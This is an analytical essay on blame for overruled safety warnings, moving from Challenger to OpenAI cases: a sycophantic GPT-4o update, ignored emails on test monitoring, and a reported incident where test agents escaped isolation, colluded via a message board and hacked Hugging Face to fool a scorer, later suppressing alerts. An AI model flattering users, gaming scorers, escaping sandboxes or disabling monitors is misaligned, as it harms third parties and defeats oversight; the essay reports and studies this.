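The Rogers Commission found the decision process seriously flawed. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall's managers for trying to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. NASA had made the seals a formal constraint on launching after seal damage on a 1985 flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row without the most senior shuttle officials knowing.

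Those officials didn't know about the argument with Thiokol either. Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, decided not to tell them, although a colleague had recommended doing so. Late that night Reinartz and Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, about the ships that would recover the boosters, but Mulloy didn't mention the engineers' warning.

By Chockler and Halpern's measure, Aldrich could have had high responsibility for the disaster but very little blame, because he could have stopped the launch but hadn't heard the warning. Mulloy and Reinartz had heard it, so they had much more blame. Lund's share is also large, because Hardy had said that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice, and a firm refusal would probably have stopped the launch. Lund's responsibility was 1 if Thiokol's four managers had to agree unanimously and 1/2 if three votes were enough, but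 Mulloy's share is no smaller in either case.

### Did anyone break the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger disaster because she thought it was a typical case of managers breaking safety rules under pressure. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she read the records behind the Rogers Commission's report and concluded that the commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used, and therefore how they made decisions. She told Times Higher Education that the supposed violations were "completely consistent with NASA rules".

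Vaughan calls her explanation the normalization of deviance. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), she writes that NASA accepted one case of damage to the O-ring seals, then more and more, until flying with damaged seals became routine. Engineers could examine the seals only after a flight. They fixed what they found, and each safe return suggested that the fixes had worked.

The Rogers Commission also found that managers at NASA and Thiokol failed to recognise the faulty joint as a problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the managers knew they were acting improperly. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the disaster.

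Vaughan makes a good case that the managers weren't knowingly gambling with the crew's lives. But people can follow every rule and still deserve blame for not believing what they should have, and by the end of the call the managers had heard specialists explain why this flight was different. Her account moves some of the blame from that evening to the previous years, and to whoever decided which problems senior officials needed to hear about. It is also unclear whether the rules allowed Mulloy to stay silent. He testified that the seals were a matter for his own level, while Aldrich testified that the programme required managers to bring critical problems to him.

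In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Foam had struck the shuttle on every earlier mission, and managers had come to accept it. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers asked for military satellite images of the damage. Managers refused because they had decided, without adequate data, that the wing would only need repair after landing. Their refusal is harder to defend than the Challenger decision, because the engineers wanted only a closer look and weren't asking anyone to cancel anything.

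### When is it defensible to overrule a warning?

Boisjoly told the Rogers Commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. An executive who overrules a safety team may have done nothing wrong, even if the harm then happens. But the executive should have understood the warning, weighed the drawbacks of acting on it, considered less burdensome safeguards and written down the reasons for overruling it.

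A good test of whether a decision-maker understood a warning is whether the assessor would accept the decision-maker's summary of it. William Lucas, the director of the Marshall center, would have failed this test. At about five in the morning, his staff told him that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold, but that everyone now agreed there was no problem. He testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch.

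Mulloy had good reason to worry about delays, since a fixed limit of 53°F might have stopped flights for months. But he was comparing the launch with the most disruptive alternative. In the first call that afternoon, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or later that day, which would have delayed the launch by a few hours. Like limiting the AI agent's access to files, this was a small change, and having such an option makes it much harder to excuse going ahead unchanged.

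The written reasons for overruling a warning should include the objection as well as the answer to it. Lucas saw Kilminster's signed fax but still didn't learn how strongly the engineers disagreed. The reasons also need to be dated before the outcome because of hindsight bias.

Suppose a tester warns that an AI agent has a 40% chance of leaking files. The executive launching it can explain the tester's reasoning, accepts the estimate, and has engineers limit the agent's access to files, which lowers the risk to 10%. The executive then writes down why the remaining risk doesn't justify a $20 million delay, and includes the tester's reply in the record. This decision is defensible even if the agent later leaks files. A colleague who launched a similar agent without reading the report made an indefensible decision, whether or not it leaks files.

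An executive could go through all these steps after privately deciding to launch, though this gets harder to hide over many cases. If an executive has overruled 30 warnings and never found a safeguard worth buying, the written reasons will start to look like a formality. The executive should therefore include in them a finding that would have changed the decision, such as a leak in more than two of 20 tests, so that a later reader can check whether the executive stuck to it.

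### What does an assessor owe?

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "the problem of many hands" for cases where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he rejected the ideas that whoever is at the top should answer for everything and that only the organisation as a whole is responsible. He wanted to judge people by what they personally contributed, allowing for excuses such as ignorance and compulsion. In *Ascribing Responsibility to Advisers in Government* (1983), he argued that advisers can share responsibility for a decision that someone else made.

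Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that, under their own measure, a group can be highly blameworthy even though each member has very little blameworthiness. If many fishermen exhaust a fishery, and each reasonably expects the others to overfish, each has very little blameworthiness because fishing less would have changed almost nothing. But the fishermen as a group could have saved the fishery, so the group's blameworthiness is close to 1. At an AI company, a tester, a manager, a committee and a chief executive may all handle the same warning, and each may think that someone else would have stopped a really dangerous release.

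An assessor's most basic duty is to be clear. Suppose a vague memo about the AI agent has a 30% chance of persuading the executive to postpone the launch, while a clear one has a 60% chance. If launching carries a 40% chance of a leak, the overall chance of a leak is 28% after the vague memo and 16% after the clear one. Writing clearly takes very little effort, so an assessor who sends the vague memo has a blameworthiness of about 0.12, the difference between those two chances. An executive who launches after reading the clear memo has a blameworthiness of 0.4, before any reduction for the downsides of postponing.

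Experts disagree about how clear Thiokol's engineers were. Edward Tufte, who writes about the design of charts, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that plotting seal damage against temperature would have made the danger plain. Boisjoly and three co-authors replied that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' argument and the data they had. That evening, Hardy certainly misunderstood Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site. McDonald opposed the launch, but when he asked his colleagues to consider a point about the backup seals, Hardy took this as support for launching.

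Persistence matters too, up to a point. Boisjoly had written to Lund about the seals the previous July, and on the night of the call he kept arguing after his managers had stopped replying. But when Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with the new recommendation, nobody spoke. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly says he was so upset that he doesn't remember the question. It would have been better if he had answered it, but that is a lot to ask of someone whose managers have just overruled him in front of their biggest customer, especially if he has no protection from retaliation.

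An assessor should take a warning higher if the person with the final say hasn't heard it. The duty is weaker once that person has understood the warning and disagreed, because an assessor who appeals every lost argument is claiming the right to decide. McDonald kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz after the call, and told them he wouldn't want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They said they would pass his concerns on, but Aldrich apparently never heard about the seals. McDonald had good reason to rely on them, but an assessor in his position could ask the decision-maker to reply personally, which would show whether the message had arrived.

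By his own account, McDonald also refused to sign the recommendation to launch. A signature increases an assessor's share of the blame when other people rely on it, as Hardy relied on Thiokol's. Lund made the right recommendation and then withdrew it, which did more harm than failing to persuade anyone would have. An assessor who believes a release is unsafe may accept the executive's decision and help carry it out carefully, but shouldn't sign a statement that the release is safe.

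These duties also affect how much credit an overruled assessor deserves. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure praise against what people would normally expect someone to do, and give more when the action required a sacrifice. A tester whose job is to send clear memos may deserve little praise for sending one. Boisjoly and McDonald went further and risked their careers, so they deserve more, even though they failed. McDonald also told the Rogers Commission about the conference call, according to the Online Ethics Center.

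### Does resigning change an assessor's share?

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches and resigned in autumn 2026, after three and a half years at the company. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from launch to launch left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He also told NPR that OpenAI's "culture is broken", Simon reports in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

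Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. The company releases models, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, which he thinks "guarantees periodic failures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He added that the failures were growing as models became more capable, and pointed to the attack on Hugging Face. NASA's engineers had treated the O-rings in much the same way, inspecting them after each flight and fixing what they found. Some faults do appear only when people use a system, which is a reason to accept small failures but not to risk a catastrophic one.

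Resigning can't reduce an assessor's share of the responsibility for launches that have already happened. Assessors who wrote accurate safety reports gave outsiders useful evidence and have little to answer for, but any who knowingly left out a danger remain responsible for the omission after they leave. It is harder to judge how their leaving affects later decisions.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks safety-minded staff should quit frontier AI companies. In his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), he argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that an American company must beat China in the race, and each company's belief that it alone would use the technology morally.

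Bengio's best evidence is about how people persuade themselves to stay. He admits that for years he played down the risks of his own research because he loved the work. He also quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, on colleagues who accepted the race as inevitable and tried only to make their own part of it safe. AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "playing with our lives". People can talk themselves into leaving too, but salaries, friendships and interesting work are usually reasons to stay.

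One argument for staying is that insiders, as Bengio concedes, have far more information and resources than the public. McDonald could tell the Rogers Commission about the conference call because he had been on it. If he and Boisjoly had resigned in 1985 over the damaged seals, the managers would probably have heard a weaker warning the following January, and investigators might have learned much less afterwards.

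Whether an assessor does more good by staying or resigning also depends on who would replace them. Suppose the assessor would persuade executives to stop two of ten harmful releases, and the replacement would stop only one. Staying then prevents one harm, so resigning does more good only if the publicity, the political pressure or the assessor's next job prevents more than one. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, which deprives it of its most effective critics. He also noted that people who leave can still be affected by what the organisation does, as a researcher who quits an AI company is by what it builds.

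Bengio could answer that each employee's reasoning resembles that of the fishermen. If 100 researchers each expect the others to stay, each can truthfully say that their own departure would change little, but all 100 leaving together might delay a model by months. This makes his appeal stronger as a call for joint action than as advice to one person. The comparison is imperfect because the fishery recovers if every fisherman cuts back, whereas if only the safety-minded employees leave, the others keep building models with fewer people to object. His advice is more convincing for researchers who improve models' capabilities than it is for assessors. He also has an interest in the answer, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI, and writes that it needs people.

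Whether an assessor should stay depends a lot on whether their warnings still change decisions. Someone whose objections have delayed two releases and led to safeguards on five others has a good reason to stay, while someone who has lost every argument for two years, and whose name on the reports mainly reassures the public, has a much weaker one. Either could guard against Bengio's kind of self-deception by writing down now what would make them leave, such as a manager removing a serious finding from a published report, and giving a dated copy to someone they trust.

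## What do OpenAI's overruled warnings about its own models show?

In April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers felt that an update to ChatGPT was slightly off, and the company released it anyway. Some time before July 2026, two employees told executives that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, and the executives kept to their schedule. Harm followed both times. The two employees deserve more credit than the testers because they identified a problem that the company could have fixed.

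### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In one complaint collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user told ChatGPT about stopping medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and it replied that it was proud of them.

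To review such updates, OpenAI staff ran automated tests of skills like maths and coding, and of the model's personality. They also ran safety tests that could block a release, but these mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced model designers talked to the new version in what OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". If all this went well, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of ChatGPT users and looked at how they rated and used it.

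The automated results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers worried about a change in tone and style, and some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of them explicitly named sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI's release process had no test for it.

As OpenAI describes it, the company had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags" of its testers. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it has since called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, staff could see from early use that the model was behaving badly. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday 28 April, which took about a day.

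The trial with users was weaker evidence than it looked, because people often like flattery and the trial could hardly distinguish a better model from a more flattering one. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained the model, and it believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. So users' ratings probably helped to cause the fault, and similar ratings then helped to get the update approved. In OpenAI's account, the testers' unease was the only result of the review that pointed to the problem.

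### How much credit does "slightly off" earn?

Strictly speaking, the testers may not have given a warning. Their remark fails most of the tests for matching a warning to a harm. It didn't identify a harm or a cause, and OpenAI doesn't report that any tester recommended a delay. The comments on tone came closer to identifying the harm, since flattery is partly a matter of tone, but they would have applied equally to a model that was too blunt.

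The testers noticed something the automated tests missed. How much weight their remark deserved depends on how often they said similar things about other updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers call 60% of the faulty updates and 30% of the sound ones "slightly off". The remark then raises the chance of a serious fault from 10% to 18%. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year, but it hasn't published what the testers said about the others, so outsiders can't work out the real figures.

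An 18% chance of an unknown fault might not justify cancelling a release, but it would easily justify spending a day asking the testers what bothered them. By the cost-loss rule, if that day would find the fault, the delay is worthwhile whenever a faulty release does more than about five and a half times as much harm as the delay. OpenAI could also have run a quick check with either of the two public sets of sycophancy tests that Georgetown Law points to. OpenAI's account mentions no such follow-up. The company had reason to doubt that a vague feeling should outweigh good test results, but it was much less reasonable to release the update without investigating that feeling.

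Nearly everything outsiders know about the testers comes from OpenAI's own account, written a week after the release. By then the company knew what had gone wrong, and it wrote that the testers "were hinting at something important". If the update had made the model rude, the testers' remark would now look like a hint of rudeness. But a tester's report may have been more specific than OpenAI's summary of it. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what internal reports existed, and neither answer is in OpenAI's account.

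OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and trials with users look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, and planned to add a trial phase for some updates, where users could volunteer to give feedback before release.

Acting on vaguer objections will probably lead OpenAI to delay more good updates as well as more bad ones. The new tests could help it tell the two apart, because they are designed to detect the fault directly. Testers could also help by writing down an example of what felt wrong. Three months later, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for independent verification.

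### The emails about monitoring

The employees' complaint in 2026 was much more specific. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), published on 29 September, two of them emailed top executives months before the attack on Hugging Face because they were worried that OpenAI wasn't appropriately monitoring its newest models while testing their abilities. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the version of the article in Business Standard (2026), the employees told the Times that OpenAI added no security measures in response.

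The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) gives a longer account of the same article. Two employees said that staff had spent months raising concerns about testing, and that the company ignored them or acted too slowly. Employees also said that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the everyday decisions about security, though that doesn't show that either man answered the emails.

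OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes every security report or concern seriously and has internal channels for raising them. He said it was improving its practices as models became more capable but needed to move faster. He also said it had slowed some development to strengthen security. In his reported reply, he neither disputed the emails nor explained the executives' answer to them.

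| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Two employees told executives that monitoring during tests was inadequate | Emails that The New York Times viewed |
| Executives answered that testing had to move quickly | The New York Times, apparently from the same exchange |
| OpenAI added no security measures in response | The employees, speaking anonymously |
| OpenAI's monitors of models' reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the attack | OpenAI |
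| When exactly the employees wrote, which tests they meant, what monitoring they wanted and how likely they thought harm was | Not public |

It isn't clear whether the employees' warning applied to the attack. The model that did most to drive the attack began the relevant training only in May or June, so emails sent months before July may have been written before that training began. The executives' answer was also about releasing models on time, which wouldn't have been a reason to hurry tests of that model, an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release. The employees may have been criticising OpenAI's testing in general, in which case the attack fits their warning, or a particular set of tests unrelated to the attack.

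Even so, the employees' warning was better than the testers' remark, because it identified a missing safeguard and reached people who could provide one. Like the State Department's dissent on Iraq, it could be checked before the outcome was known, because an executive could have asked which tests had monitoring. If the employees meant tests like those in July, OpenAI has since confirmed that they were right. But nobody has reported that they predicted models would break into another company's systems, so they haven't earned credit for forecasting the attack.

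The executives' reported answer falls well short of the conditions for defensibly overruling a warning. They gave the release date as a reason for not slowing down, but that alone can't show that a risk is worth taking, and they offered no estimate of the danger and no less burdensome safeguard. They may have given better reasons elsewhere, and monitoring does add a real burden, since OpenAI's later system needed about a fifth more computing power.

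### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of problems called ExploitGym. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks with little human direction. As usual in its tests of dangerous capabilities, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards that its public products have. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but they got out and broke into several outside systems.

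They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July, according to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

Forlini (2026) explained in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to realise its own agents were responsible for the attack. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data.

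OpenAI invited two researchers from the outside evaluator METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unauthorised message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

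The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours they had found a way to produce an answer for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. Many of them had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board came from those 198.

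The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this worry affected some drafting decisions, though they stand by their findings.

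### Would monitoring have prevented the attack?

OpenAI thinks it probably could have detected the agents before they breached Hugging Face. It already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models and flag misbehaviour, but it had concentrated on models writing code for staff. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents were very open in their reasoning. Some wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway, while others refused to take part for that reason.

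But OpenAI's estimate is about the monitoring it had in late August, after weeks of studying this attack. The monitoring it could have switched on when the employees wrote might have been worse. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that the researchers' work did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, so it doesn't confirm the estimate.

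An alert also prevents nothing unless somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several chances OpenAI had to act before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.

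In early July the agents' activity knocked out part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. The company repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the breach. The leaders handling that problem didn't understand that agents were communicating with each other, although the team had seen this happen in May. As in Israel in 1973, the people making decisions hadn't heard about an important sign that others had noticed.

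If better monitoring had an 80% chance of producing an alert in time, and staff had a 50% chance of stopping the test when they got it, monitoring would have had a 40% chance of preventing the attack. The decision on 27 June suggests that 50% may be too high. If the chance that staff would stop the test was 20%, the chance of preventing the attack falls to 16%. OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar lesson, because it now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

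Later events also give reason for doubt. In September one of OpenAI's newest models got onto the internet despite new safeguards, and a review found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. The next month OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

The monitoring the employees seem to have wanted would therefore have improved OpenAI's chances, perhaps by a lot, but it wouldn't have made the company safe. Not knowing what the agents were doing in July would be a weaker excuse than usual for any leaders who had received the emails, because they knew that OpenAI might not notice what its models were doing in tests and had declined a chance to find out.

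Pachocki's explanation was that OpenAI had underestimated the model, which left open whether any assessor had seen the danger. The emails make it more likely that some staff saw the gap, but they don't show whether anyone asked for monitoring on these particular tests.

### California's case that the attack was foreseeable

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state argues that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the safeguards they needed. It claims that this endangered the public enough to count as a public nuisance, and that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

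The state also relies on OpenAI's history. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If many of the 80 happened before July and OpenAI knew about them at the time, another loss of control was easy to foresee. If OpenAI found most of them afterwards, when it searched old records for similar behaviour, they are much weaker evidence of what it knew in June. The gap between 80 and 27 matters more to the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

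People debating blame will probably quote OpenAI's own words. In its technical report, OpenAI wrote that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post from the same day, it wrote that they "should have". The blog post's wording is closer to admitting a mistake, because "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible.

Experts disagree about how foreseeable the attack was, partly because they describe it at different levels of detail. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called it an open secret that AI developers had long expected an incident like this. But one of the outside investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that they had assumed reports of agents leaving each other notes were garbled, and hadn't expected to find 1,200 separate agents forming large teams. It was probably foreseeable that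 a capable agent would some day escape from a test, but hardly anyone seems to have predicted cooperation on this scale. California has the better argument if it only needs to show that an escape was foreseeable, since monitoring would have been a sensible precaution against both escape and cooperation.

The emails could help the state prove that executives knew about a weakness in testing and put the schedule first. They would also make it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody had thought of the problem. They could support the deception claim too, if OpenAI publicly praised its monitoring while employees were telling executives it was inadequate. Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, the day after the article appeared, so the state may be able to read the whole exchange.

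The warnings can't prove that the executives foresaw an attack on another company, or that monitoring would have stopped it. A court would also need to see what other complaints the executives received that spring, since ignoring one of 200 would be less damning than ignoring the only one.

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests. That makes OpenAI look less unusual, but it hardly helps the company argue that the attack was unforeseeable, because OpenAI could have prepared for a problem that every lab recognises. Pusateri also points to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. These are good reasons to trust the company more in future, but they aren't relevant to what it knew before the attack.

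The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI organisations it is suing. If the court counted 80 incidents, each as one violation by each organisation, the total would be only $400,000. Bonta also wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. Those orders would probably matter much more than the penalties.

### Why these warnings became public

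Outsiders know about the testers' unease because OpenAI had to explain a failed release, and about the emails because journalists were investigating an attack. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) also appeared only after OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. It cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in 2022.

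Suppose OpenAI's executives overrule 50 warnings in a year, and harm follows three of them. If the public hears only about those three, every overruled warning will seem to have been right, though only 6% were. By the cost-loss rule, 6% might still be far too high for the executives to ignore, but nobody can judge this from the three publicized cases alone.

Employees' and executives' incentives skew the sample of warnings that become public. An employee whose warning came true after executives ignored it has a strong motive to talk to a journalist. Employees have much less reason to talk if their warning led to a quiet fix or the disaster they predicted never came. Executives could publish the warnings they were right to overrule, but that would reveal how often their staff object.

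The New York Times' article reports that in July researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. The researchers said OpenAI at first questioned their methods. Stuckey later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. Nobody has reported that an attacker used the weakness, and most people would never have heard of the warning if it had not become news as background to the attack on Hugging Face.

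METR wants AI companies to systematically log every incident of this kind and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such a log would show how often agents misbehave, including when nobody gets hurt, but it would leave out warnings that weren't followed by an incident.

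## Should OpenAI have told police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker?

In June 2025 some of OpenAI's staff wanted to warn Canadian police about a ChatGPT user who had been describing gun violence. The company banned the account but didn't contact the police. Eight months later the user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. Even given what it knew in June, OpenAI probably should have contacted the police, but the public still doesn't know who decided against it or exactly what the reviewers had read.

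### From the banned account to the lawsuits

Van Rootselaar described the violence to ChatGPT over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed it. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the police. OpenAI closed the account instead. Van Rootselaar opened a second one, which the company found only after the attack, once her name was public.

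On 10 February 2026 the attacker killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. About 25 other people were injured. OpenAI then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Later that month it confirmed that it had banned her account without referring it to police, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

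The parents of a critically wounded girl sued on 9 March (The Associated Press, 2026). In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the town in a published letter that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the authorities. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

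Families of seven victims filed suits in California a few days later. Students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed 30 more on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for these suits, because it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit on 21 September, and by November OpenAI faced 41 suits.

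### Who decided not to call?

Two summaries of the Wall Street Journal's reporting disagree about who decided not to call the police. The Decoder reports that management made the decision, while Quiroz-Gutierrez writes in Fortune that the dozen employees debated the question and decided themselves not to alert anyone.

The plaintiffs all blame people senior to the employees who reviewed the account. They claim that two of those employees thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat and recommended contacting Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leadership rejected the review team's advice (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

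The 30 suits from September are more specific and blame the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane. One teacher's complaint alleges that Lehane or somebody under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it (Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The teacher makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that the plaintiff believes it but doesn't know it first-hand.

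Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him, and he denied that politics or public relations played any part. In the remarks Bond quotes, he doesn't say who made the decision.

If the dozen employees made the decision themselves, the failure was mostly theirs, and only those who argued for calling the police deserve credit. If an executive refused a clear recommendation to call, that executive overruled a warning and bears much of the blame. In a third version, which would fit most of the reporting, two reviewers recommended a call, most of their colleagues disagreed, and a manager sided with the majority. Both "leaders overruled safety staff" and "staff decided not to call" would then be partly true. OpenAI's internal messages from June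 2025 could settle this, but they aren't public.

### Credible but not imminent

OpenAI says the account didn't meet its standard for calling the police. In 2025 that standard was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see at the time.

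This doesn't necessarily contradict the plaintiffs. They allege that the reviewers found the threat credible, and a threat can be credible without being imminent. The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so anyone who judged in June that no attack was imminent may well have been right.

But imminence was itself a poor standard. An imminent attack is a reason to call immediately. If an attack is months away, a call might do more good, because the police have more time to talk to the family and find out whether there are guns in the house. The best argument for requiring imminence is that people's intentions change, and a forecast of what a teenager will do next winter is much less reliable than one about tomorrow. That is a reason to describe the risk to the police cautiously, and it may sometimes be a reason not to call, but it shouldn't rule out a call whenever an attack isn't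 imminent.

The ban was supposed to stop ChatGPT from helping Van Rootselaar, but it did nothing about the danger she posed without ChatGPT. It also cut off the conversations that had alarmed the reviewers, so if she had obeyed it, OpenAI would have had no further chance to notice that the danger was growing.

Outsiders can't yet judge how alarming those conversations were. Mother Jones magazine published parts of her chats in the autumn, and The Canadian Press summarises them in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). ChatGPT reportedly praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed as "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. It also reportedly told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction. The summary doesn't date the messages, so it's unclear whether the reviewers saw them, and any from the second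 account can't have influenced the June 2025 decision. The messages are more relevant to the separate claim that ChatGPT helped her.

### What would 400 referrals look like?

The following figures are invented. Suppose OpenAI flags 10,000 accounts for violent content, and five of them belong to future attackers. Staff refer 400 accounts to the police, including four of those five. Then 396 of the 400 referrals, or 99%, concern people who would not have attacked anyone.

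These staff would be very good at their job. They catch 80% of the attackers and refer only 4% of everyone else, which gives them a d′ of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for Team A. Most of their referrals are still false alarms because only one flagged account in 2,000 belongs to a future attacker. Among the accounts they refer, the figure is one in 100.

The police won't stop every attacker they hear about. If they stop one in four, the 400 referrals prevent one attack, so each referral has a 0.25% chance of preventing one. By the cost-loss rule, the referrals are worthwhile if an attack is more than 400 times as bad as the average harm from a referral.

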